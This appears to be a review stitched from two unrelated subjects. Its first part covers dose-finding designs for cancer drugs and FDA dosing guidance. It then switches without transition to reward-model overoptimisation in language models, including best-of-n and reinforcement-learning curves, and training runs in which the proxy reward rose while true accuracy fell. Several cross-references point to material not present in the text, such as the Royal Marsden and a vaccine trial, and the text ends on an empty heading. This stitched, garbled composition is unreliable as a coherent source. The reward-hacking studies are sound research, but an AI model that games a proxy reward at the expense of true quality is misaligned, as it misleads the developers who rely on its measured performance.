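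The effect of escalating the dose without regard to efficacy is clearer in scenario 2. The traditional design most often recommends dose 4, which has a response rate of 40%, half the rate at dose 2. Under the traditional design, 49% of trial patients respond, compared with 69% under the isotonic design.

However, the simulations don't isolate the benefit of allowing for a peak. Efficacy never falls in scenario 5, yet the local logistic design finds the right dose about twice as often as the traditional one. That advantage must come from something else, such as the more permissive toxicity rule or the use of efficacy results throughout the trial, and the same features probably help in the other scenarios. A cleaner test would change only the assumption about efficacy.

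The local logistic design is more accurate, but in scenario 1 about 22% of its patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, compared with 17% under the traditional design. The rate is higher because more patients receive the higher doses.

The slope-sign design performs well given how few patients it uses. With fewer than 12 patients, it found the right dose in 41% of trials, averaged over the six scenarios, compared with 32% for the traditional design with 30 patients. The quadratic, isotonic and local logistic designs averaged 45%, 54% and 58%. Zang and colleagues advise against the quadratic design because its performance varies so much with the shape of the curve. It also got worse when they increased the number of doses from four to eight. But when they set the true response rates at 40%, 60%, 80%, 70% and 55%, with minimal toxicity, it found the right dose in about 61% of trials, compared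 with 51% for the local logistic design.

No design does well in scenario 6. The scenario is a poor test of whether a design can find a plateau, because the plateau begins at dose 3, where the toxicity rate is already 40%. Only doses 1 and 2 are safe, and efficacy rises between them. The difficulty is recognising that dose 3 is too toxic. The safety rule often fails to do this, because at least two of the first three patients at that dose have dose-limiting toxicities only 35% of the time. The isotonic design recommends an unsafe dose in 39% of trials and the local logistic design in 43%. The traditional design does so in only 14%, but in 45% of trials it recommends dose 1, where just one patient in ten responds.

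Zang and colleagues conclude that when efficacy may not keep rising with dose, finding the best dose is much harder than finding a maximum tolerated dose. At each step the better dose may be above or below the current one, and a trial of 30 patients provides little evidence about which. All their designs also need tumour response to be measured soon after treatment starts, so that it can guide the next dose assignment.

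### Candidate curves, plateaus and trade-offs

*Early-phase Dose-finding Design for Molecularly Targeted Agents* (Wages, 2013) presents a method, developed with Christopher Tait, in which statisticians list all the plausible shapes for the dose-efficacy curve before the trial. For six doses, they use 11 candidates. Six peak, each at a different dose, and five have a plateau, each starting at a different one of the first five doses. For example, the candidate that peaks at dose 3 has response rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%.

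To fit a candidate, statisticians raise all its rates to the same power, which they estimate from the data. For example, squaring rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% gives 16%, 25%, 36%, 25%, 16% and 9%, which changes the rates but not the ranking of the doses by efficacy. After each group of patients, they calculate how probable each candidate is and use the most probable one to estimate efficacy. They fit toxicity separately, with a curve that always rises with dose.

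Early in the trial, the design randomises new patients among the acceptable doses in proportion to their estimated response rates. Three doses with estimates of 20%, 30% and 50%, for example, are assigned with those probabilities. Later, every patient gets the dose with the highest estimate. In simulations with 30 patients, the first ten of them randomised, Wages's design selected the right dose in 50% of trials in a scenario almost identical to Zang and colleagues' scenario 1, and in 62% with the true rates of their scenario 3. The local logistic design selected it in 54% and 63%. Wages allowed a slightly higher toxicity rate of 35%, so these small differences mean little.

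Riviere, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Phase I/II Dose-Finding Design for Molecularly Targeted Agent*, chose a formula for drugs that doctors expect to reach a plateau. Their motivating case was a French trial of propranolol in angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. The formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γ₀ + γ₁v.

Here v is a rescaled dose that increases up to level τ and then stays constant. Because γ₁ must be positive, efficacy does the same. Estimating τ together with the other parameters gives, for each dose, a probability that the plateau begins there. Like the Emax model, the formula can't describe a fall in efficacy.

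If investigators always give the dose that currently looks best, they may never collect the results that would correct an early mistake. Riviere and colleagues found this to be a serious problem in trials with six or more doses. One of their remedies is to randomise between the doses whose probability of being the start of the plateau is close to the highest. The permitted gap shrinks from 20 percentage points at the start of the trial to zero at the end. Suppose half the patients have been treated, so the gap is 10 points, and the probabilities for four doses are 5%, 40%, 35% and 20%. Only doses 2 and 3 are within 10 points of the highest, so statisticians take dose 2 as the start of the plateau with probability 40/75, or 53%, and dose 3 with probability 47%.

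Their other remedy is to set a minimum worthwhile gain in response rate. The plateau begins at the highest dose whose estimated response rate exceeds that of the next lower dose by at least this amount. This makes explicit how small a gain to ignore, a decision the Emax model leaves open.

All these methods need the doses ranked by strength, which isn't always possible. Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), in *An information-theoretic Phase I/II design for molecularly targeted agents*, worked on a trial that compared six schedules for combining an immunotherapy with chemotherapy in children with neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue. The doctors couldn't say which of three schedules was the most toxic, and there were 48 plausible orders of efficacy.

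Mozgunov and Jaki instead compare each schedule with a target. They divide patients into those with a response and no toxicity, those with neither, and those with toxicity. If the true shares are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and the target shares are g₁, g₂ and g₃, the distance from the target is

δ = g₁²/θ₁ + g₂²/θ₂ + g₃²/θ₃ − 1.

The distance is zero only if all three shares match the target, and it grows without limit as any share approaches zero. The next patients receive the schedule with the smallest estimated distance.

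One of Mozgunov and Jaki's illustrative targets is 1% toxicity and a 99% response rate among patients without toxicity. The distance from this target is 1.4 for a schedule with 20% toxicity and a 50% response rate, 1.3 for one with 30% toxicity and 60% response, and 1.7 for one with 50% and 70%, so the schedule with 30% toxicity is the best of the three. Because the target is so extreme, the first term dominates the distance, and the method essentially picks the schedule that gives the largest share of patients a response without toxicity (40%, 42% and 35% for the three schedules).

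In the version without a curve, statisticians estimate each schedule's rates only from the patients who received it. This avoids any assumption about shape, but results from one schedule provide no information about its neighbours, which is a real loss in a trial of at most 40 patients. The method can also get stuck on one schedule before trying the best one, so Mozgunov and Jaki also offer a randomised version.

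### Weighing benefit against harm

*Adaptive phase I-II clinical trial designs identifying optimal biological doses* (Zang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups designs into those driven by efficacy, those based on a utility score, and those with several measures of efficacy. The isotonic design belongs to the first group, and the paper includes a real trial that used it.

In a utility-based design, doctors give each possible outcome a score. A response without toxicity usually scores 100, and toxicity without a response scores 0. If a response with toxicity scores 60 and neither outcome scores 40, the average score at a dose is

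60 × response rate + 40 × (1 − toxicity rate).

A dose with 50% response and 10% toxicity has a utility score of 66, while one with 55% response and 25% toxicity has a score of 63. The first is therefore optimal under this definition, even if both doses are safe enough and the second is more effective. This means that utility can peak at a middle dose even when efficacy keeps rising with dose.

*Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares seven designs, most of which use some form of utility. The simulated trials had four doses and up to 30 patients, with efficacy curves that rose, stayed flat, peaked or reached a plateau. Sun, Lin and colleagues ran 80,000 trials for each shape, half of them with no acceptable dose. An acceptable dose had a toxicity rate of at most 35% and a response rate of at least 25%.

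The STEIN design found the right dose most often on rising, peaked and plateau curves. Like the isotonic design, it fits a curve with each dose as the peak, but it then averages the curves, giving more weight to those that fit the results better. The averaging makes it less dependent on a single patient's response. To choose the final dose, STEIN subtracts 0.33 times the toxicity rate from the response rate, and a further 1.09 times the toxicity rate if toxicity exceeds the limit. A dose with 55% response and 30% toxicity scores 0.45, but one with the same response and 40% toxicity, which is above the limit, scores −0.02.

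STEIN was much weaker when no dose was acceptable, because it still recommended one more often than most competing designs did. A design called PRINTE was the best at recommending none, so a developer who mainly fears taking a useless drug into larger trials might prefer it.

On flat curves, the UBI design came first and PRINTE second. The lowest dose is always the right one on a flat curve, which favours designs that tend to err on the low side. When UBI and PRINTE chose a wrong dose, it was too low about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for STEIN.

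The comparison does not show which definition of the best dose is preferable, because Sun and colleagues kept generating true rates until the best dose was the same under all seven designs' definitions. This excluded cases where the definitions conflict. They also cite an earlier comparison that applied the same utility score to every design, in which two designs built around that score, BOIN12 and uTPI, performed best.

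Combining two drugs makes the problem harder because efficacy depends on both doses. Jiménez and Tighiouart (2022), in *A Bayesian Design for Dual-Agent Dose Optimization with Targeted Therapies*, model this relationship with cubic splines, which join cubic curves smoothly and so can bend more than once. Their simulated trials have 96 patients, 30 to explore toxicity and 66 to look for the best combination.

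Takeda and Kojima's 2026 design is simpler and covers a new drug both alone and combined with an established one. The motivating trial tests five doses of a new lung cancer drug, alone and with either of two doses of erlotinib. The design divides these options into smaller trials within which toxicity can only rise, and uses the results of one to choose where the next should start.

Doctors move the main group of patients up or down a dose based on toxicity alone. The cut-offs come from a formula, so the decisions can be tabulated before the trial begins. If the target toxicity rate is 30%, and 18% and 42% count as clearly too low and too high, patients go up a dose when the observed rate is at most 24% and down when it exceeds 36%. With three patients, the group goes up a dose if none has a toxicity, stays if one does, and goes down if two do.

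The design uses efficacy data in backfilling, in which investigators give additional patients a dose that the trial has already passed. While the main group waits for its toxicity results, these patients receive the admissible dose with the highest utility, chosen from the lowest dose with a sufficient response rate upwards. The trial continues to higher doses even if efficacy has begun to fall, but it also collects more evidence about the lower ones. In the vaccine trial, backfilling could have put more patients on the second dose.

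### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Project Optimus* is an initiative to change how companies choose doses for cancer drugs. According to the agency, companies too often begin the trials intended to support approval before they have studied the dose properly. On 8 August 2024 the FDA (2024) announced its final guidance on the subject, replacing a January 2023 draft.

In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to compare several dosages before they apply for approval. It defines an optimised dosage as one that maximises the balance of benefit and risk, or achieves the desired effect with the least toxicity. This is broader than the optimal biological dose, and it includes how often and for how long patients take the drug. In addition to dose-limiting toxicities, the FDA wants companies to assess milder persistent symptoms and how many patients interrupt, reduce or stop treatment.

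The FDA recommends comparing doses in a trial that randomises patients to parallel fixed-dose groups. Adaptive designs can help choose the doses for this trial, and the guidance also suggests backfilling to help choose them. The FDA adds that companies may consider hiding the dose from patients and investigators, who might otherwise expect the higher dose to work better.

The trial does not need to be large enough to prove that one dose is better than another. If the true response rates were 40% and 50%, a conventional test would need about 388 patients per dose for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 40 patients per dose, the better dose would still have more responses in about 79% of trials. That may be good enough for choosing a dose, especially if the side effects also clearly favour one dose.

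The guidance isn't binding, so companies can take another approach. But the FDA may halt a trial if a company hasn't adequately justified the dose, and it doesn't accept a fast-track development programme as a reason for failing to do so. The guidance does not specifically address some treatments, including cancer vaccines and cell and gene therapies.

FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still listed the 2024 guidance as final in mid-2026. The agency's draft *Oncology Therapeutic Radiopharmaceuticals* (2025) gives separate recommendations for radioactive cancer drugs, which companies should read alongside that guidance. FDA's *Statistical designs and considerations* describes a project the agency supports on dose optimisation, drug combinations and trials in several diseases, which began in September 2025 at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Ying Yuan, who co-authored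 the isotonic and local logistic designs, is one of the project's leaders.

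## What happens to true quality as a learned reward is optimised

Gao and colleagues used a gold model to score the answers, which let them trace in fine detail how true reward changes under optimisation. Later researchers have reused their method and formulas and found that true reward often rises and then falls, but can also level off, keep rising or fall from the start.

### The gold-model experiment

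In most runs, Gao and colleagues optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which answered a broad range of written instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. These labels were more consistent than human labels usually are, because human annotators often disagree.

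They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

For a single prompt, the gold score of the chosen answer can change erratically as the number of samples grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward among 10 samples was "A sponge" (gold score 0.48). Among 100 samples it was an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and among 30,000 it was one about a pothole (0.55). Most people would surely prefer the sponge to the pothole, so even the gold score is sometimes a poor guide to human judgement.

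Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the average gold score. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted gold scores well in a new experiment with up to 60,000.

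### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd, and the peak is at

d = α/(2β).

Substituting this into the formula gives a maximum gold score of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.)

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. By the usual KL formula, best-of-n reaches this divergence at roughly n = 1,400.

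| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is flat around its peak. A hundred samples give 94% of the maximum, and going from 1,407 to 60,000 samples loses only 7% of it. The gold score would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. With these coefficients, a developer who draws too many samples mostly wastes computing power.

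The KL figures are approximate. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that the usual formula gives an upper bound, so the true divergence can be lower. This does not change the n at which the peak falls, because Gao and colleagues used the same formula to calculate d for their best-of-n results.

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd ln d. The slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

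d = exp(α/β − 1).

At the peak, the gold score is β times d. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gold score is 1.36. Coefficients from one formula can't be used in the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, as in the best-of-n example, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at d = 54.6, or nearly 3,000 nats.

It also takes much more KL divergence to raise or lower the gold score with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting policy produces, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a policy also increase the divergence without affecting either reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn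 against using KL divergence to compare how much pressure different methods apply. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences.

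The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

A KL penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping training earlier would, but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

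Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement-learning formula to predict the effect of training a new reward model several times during optimisation. If k rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is higher by βd ln k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, splitting the same distance into two rounds would add 0.94 to the score of 1.36. They left this prediction for others to test.

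### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its starting point, the greatest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

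√min(ln M, K).

The argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply. The first comes from the KL divergence. For any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so no policy within the budget can gain more than that.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these answers. The best of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln m), so the gain can't be much more than σ√(2 ln 2M). The limit is lower if only some of the answers are relevant to a given prompt.

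With σ = 1 and every answer relevant, the gain can be at most about 3.8 with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000, so five hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a proxy can come within a constant factor of these limits, even if annotators sometimes prefer the worse answer.

To test how the gain depends on the amount of data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts for any n up to 8,192.

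For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak score. A line in ln M accounted for 99.0%, one in √M for 80.3% and one in M for 57.1%. The data clearly rule out √M and M but hardly distinguish between √(ln M) and ln M. Tests on the larger proxies favoured √(ln M). When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits were somewhat looser, and ln M did very slightly better for the smallest proxies.

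In this theory, the attainable gain levels off once K exceeds what the data support, but it never falls. An actual policy can still get worse, because it is optimised against an imperfect proxy. We can't estimate from the fits how often that happens or how large the fall is, because they include only the peak for each proxy.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, while a setting restrains how far the model moves from its starting point. The lack of a separate reward model to exploit does not necessarily protect these methods from overoptimisation.

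Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found otherwise in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts, training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of restraint each. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

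With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When restraint was weak, the largest models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model moved much further from its starting point and deteriorated almost immediately. But the largest model showed little or no fall when trained with IPO, so the shape of the curve depended on both the method and the size of the model.

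Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the fits don't identify a single best formula.

Developers could learn little from training measures about whether true quality was falling. A model trained in this way implicitly assigns each answer a reward based on how much more probable training has made it. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately these rewards predicted preferences and the win rate.

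### Training runs in which true quality fell

Several reports from 2026 describe reinforcement learning that raised the proxy reward while an independent measure of quality fell. In some of them, the proxy was a hand-written scoring rule or a sum of several scores, so measured quality can fall even without a learned reward model.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on rubrics, lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A model trained on medical questions improved on both the proxy and a separate gold score until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, 44 points above the gold score, which had therefore fallen to about 28%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gold scores came from different benchmarks than the training questions, so the falls may reflect specialisation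 in the training material as well as flaws in the rubrics.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the training reward was a sum of points for searching, citing sources, using the right format and giving the correct answer. The true reward was accuracy, the share of held-out questions on which the model's answer exactly matched the reference. Both rose early in training, but by step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50 and accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model could earn most of the points without answering correctly, which was the hardest part of the task.

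The largest fall occurred because answers became too long to finish. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes/no legal questions but rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2% without rising first. Early checkpoints scored 50%, 44% and 33%. Answers grew until they reached the limit of 256 tokens (pieces of text), which usually cut off the final line with the "yes" or "no". The share of properly formatted answers fell from 90% to 10.9%.

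Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, although it answered only about 35 after training. Sahoo and Shenk treat this as weak evidence that the model's legal ability survived. Unanswered questions lowered the overall measured accuracy, much as patients whom doctors could not evaluate for response may have lowered the benefit rates at the Royal Marsden.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that search through possible plans using a reward learned from people's or a computer's preferences. They measured true reward in the simulator. They also let the robots plan with the true reward, which gave them a control that the language-model studies lack.

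When a planner used a learned reward, harder search cut a running robot's true score from 480 to 262. With the true reward, harder search raised the score from 884 to 980, so the learned reward caused the decline. For a hopping robot, harder search lowered the true score with both rewards, from 468 to 356 with the learned one and from 575 to 396 with the true one. The planner simulated only 20 steps ahead, which was too short to predict that the robot would fall over. A decline under stronger optimisation is therefore not always evidence of a bad reward model.

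Training the reward model on more comparisons sometimes stopped harder search from lowering the true score. In a drawer-opening task, harder search lowered the score from 707 to 504 with 500 comparisons, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. In a plate-sliding task, harder search still lowered the score from 977 to 319 with 2,000 comparisons.

A rising average score can also hide a growing problem. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robots succeeded at their tasks more often as optimisation continued, while one kind of failure became more common. Both measures came from the simulator and did not depend on the reward.

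### How common falls are

Researchers are more likely to write up a training run if something interesting goes wrong, so these cases don't show how often true quality falls. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, come closer to a count, though only for best-of-n. They used a public collection of answers that 13 learned reward models had scored on five kinds of task (mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions), giving 65 pairs of task and reward model. Each prompt had 32 answers, and the true reward was whether an answer passed a correctness check.

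The tail excess for each pair is the accuracy of the four highest-scored answers to each prompt minus the accuracy of all 32. If it is negative, the answers with the highest proxy reward are less accurate on average than answers picked at random. It was negative in 6 of the 65 pairs, all of them in programming.

| Reward model (programming) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (percentage points) |
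|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

Only Eurus-7B met the strict definition of a rise followed by a fall, and the 95% confidence interval for its fall was 1.8 to 10.0 points. The curve for Skywork-Llama-8B had the same shape, but its fall was too uncertain to count. For the other four, a single random answer was better than any selection by the reward model. These curves fall without rising, so counting only curves with a single peak would miss some of the most harmful cases.

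These results fit a broader classification by Khalaf and colleagues, which Wahi summarises. Under best-of-n, true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then rise. Gui and colleagues found examples of the first three.

The overall rate of 6 out of 65, about 9%, describes none of the tasks well, because the rate was 6 out of 13 in programming and zero in the other four. The rate also depended on which language model had written the answers. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess in programming was +13 points on answers from one model and −13 on answers from another. The count also changes slightly with the definition. When Gui and colleagues used the top two answers instead of the top four, one science pair also became negative.

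The count probably understates how often quality falls under heavier optimisation. With 32 samples, the KL divergence is only 2.5 nats. The invented best-of-n curve that peaks at 1,407 samples would still be rising at 32, so it would not count as a fall. Dose-finding trials likewise cannot detect a fall in efficacy above their highest dose. Reinforcement learning usually produces a much larger KL divergence, and there appears to be no comparable survey of it. The answers also came from language models released in 2024, so the rate for current systems may differ.

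In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school-level problems. Four reward models scored every answer both with and without the question, producing 16 curves of accuracy against n, up to n = 256.

In 13 of the 16 curves, accuracy peaked before n = 256, but in 12 of these the later drop was 1.1 percentage points or less, and chance could explain it. Pfizer's statisticians suspected that chance could also explain apparent falls in drug trials. None of the eight curves with the normal input (question and answer together) had a statistically supported fall.

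The exception was the Tulu-3 8B reward model when it scored MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had fallen by 6.0 points at 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). With the questions included, accuracy peaked at 64 samples and then fell by only 0.5 points, which is compatible with no real fall.

The unfamiliar format, rather than the missing questions, may have caused much of the fall in the version without questions, where the answer appeared as a message from the user. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced each question with a placeholder saying that it had been omitted, the peak moved to 96 samples and the drop shrank to 0.8 points, which was again compatible with chance.

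## Why true quality keeps rising, levels off or falls

A reward model can be right about most answers and wrong about the few it scores highest. Best-of-n returns those few, so the effect of a larger n depends on how good the highest-scoring answers really are. In simple cases, we can work out that effect from the distribution of the reward model's errors.

### Why the highest scores matter most

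The proxy reward ranks all the answers that the starting policy might give to a prompt. An answer's quantile, u, is the share of answers that score lower, so an answer at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the others. The calibration curve, Q(u), is the average true reward of the answers at quantile u.

A random answer is equally likely to fall at any quantile. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. This probability grows with u at the rate n × u^(n−1), and that rate is the weight of quantile u in the final average:

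V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

V(n) is the average true reward of the answer that best-of-n returns. It is a weighted average of the calibration curve, and the weights move towards the top end as n grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues set up the problem this way in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), and Gui and colleagues build on their work.

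With n = 64, the top 1% of the ranking supplies 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, of the returned answers. Suppose that 40% of the answers in the lower half of the ranking are correct and 60% of those in the upper half. In the last column of the table, the reward model is flawed so that only 10% of the answers in its top 1% are correct.

| Samples (n) | Weight on the top 1% | Accuracy without the flaw | Accuracy with the flaw |
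|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 59.4% | 56.9% |
| 64 | 47% | 60.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 99% | 60.0% | 10.3% |

The flaw causes a loss of half a percentage point on a random answer and 24 points at n = 64. A test that averages over all answers would hardly detect it. In general, a flaw in the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until n approaches 1/δ.

The formula depends on how the reward model ranks answers, but not on the scores themselves. Wahi gives the simplest example of a harmless error, in which a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount and still selects the same answers as a perfect one.

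### Quality or error?

Gui and colleagues analyse a reward model whose score is the true reward plus a random error. They assume the true reward has an upper and a lower limit, and the error has the same distribution for good and bad answers. When an answer gets an extremely high score, the answer may be very good, or the error may be very large. The shape of V(n) depends on which explanation is more likely.

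Suppose that good answers have a true reward of 1, bad answers have 0, and half of all answers are good. A good answer with score s must have an error of s − 1, whereas a bad one must have an error of s. If p is the probability density of the errors, then

odds that the answer is good = p(s − 1) / p(s).

The table compares three kinds of error. The density of Gaussian (normal) errors falls by a larger factor with each further unit from the centre, while the density of Laplace errors falls by the same factor each time. Student's t-distribution has heavy tails, which means that very large errors are rare but much more common than under the other two. The fewer its degrees of freedom, the heavier its tails.

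| Proxy score | Good, if errors are Gaussian (standard deviation 1) | Good, if errors are Laplace (scale 1) | Good, if errors follow Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 10 is over 10,000 times less likely than one of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, an error of 10 is 2.7 times less likely than one of 9, and the ratio is the same for errors of 100 and 99, so an extreme score is no better evidence of quality than a moderately high one. With the t-distribution, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality.

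Gui and colleagues prove in general that, as n grows, the average true reward approaches the highest possible value when errors are Gaussian and levels off somewhere between its starting value and that maximum when they are Laplace. With heavy-tailed errors, the average eventually returns to where it started, so if selection helps at all, there is a best n. In the two-valued example, the best n is 5 for t-distributed errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five.

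Even if only one answer in a million has a heavy-tailed error and the rest have Gaussian ones, true reward still eventually returns to its starting average. But at n = 1,000, the rare errors can change the average by at most 0.1% of the range of true reward, so an experiment of that size would not detect their effect.

### When bad answers have the largest errors

Gaussian errors are safe only if they are equally large for good and bad answers. Suppose good answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while bad answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. This reward model scores a good answer above a bad one 67% of the time, an accuracy within the usual range for learned reward models.

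If half of all answers are good, 67% of those with a score of 2 are good. The share falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. Bad answers score lower on average, but their scores vary more, so most of the highest-scoring answers are bad. With enough samples, best-of-n almost always returns a bad answer, which is far worse than choosing at random.

Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are Gaussian but unequal in size, stronger selection moves the average true reward towards the quality level where errors are largest. Selection therefore keeps helping if the best answers have the largest errors, but drives true reward to its lowest possible value if the worst answers do.

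### The simulated test

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated answers. They used all 162 combinations of three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error, and six correlations between proxy and true reward (from 0.5 to 0.95). For each, they generated 20,000 sets of 512 answers. They counted a fall only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop between the peak and n = 512 lay above zero.

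In the main 54 combinations, true reward was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so its average was 0 and its standard deviation was 1.

| Kind of error | Combinations | Result up to n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 6 | Kept rising in all six |
| Laplace | 6 | No clear fall |
| Student's t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | 24 | Rose and then fell in all 24 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 | No clear fall |
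| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | 6 | Kept rising in all six |
| Gaussian, larger for extreme true rewards | 6 | Kept rising in all six |

The t-distributions with 10 and 30 degrees of freedom are also heavy-tailed, so true reward must eventually return to its average. But it returns slowly, because the remaining gain shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30.

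A higher correlation between proxy and true reward delayed the fall in true reward and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the drop from 0.50 to 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was 0.02.

The other two distributions of true reward were stress tests. When answers were either right or wrong, true reward fell in 28 of 54 combinations. When true reward followed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, it fell in only 17. In that case an extreme score may come from an exceptionally good answer, so it remains informative for longer.

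In 12 further combinations, the size of the Gaussian errors depended on quality. True reward was still rising at n = 512 in all six cases where better answers had larger errors, but it fell in four of the six where worse answers did. The largest drop was 1.94, which must have left the average below that of a random answer, because no answer had a true reward above 1.73. In one of the four cases, the reward model had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so good overall accuracy does not rule out a fall in true reward.

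These simulations confirm the calculations and show how large n must be before a fall becomes visible. They can't show which kinds of error real reward models make, because the researchers chose the simulated errors.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

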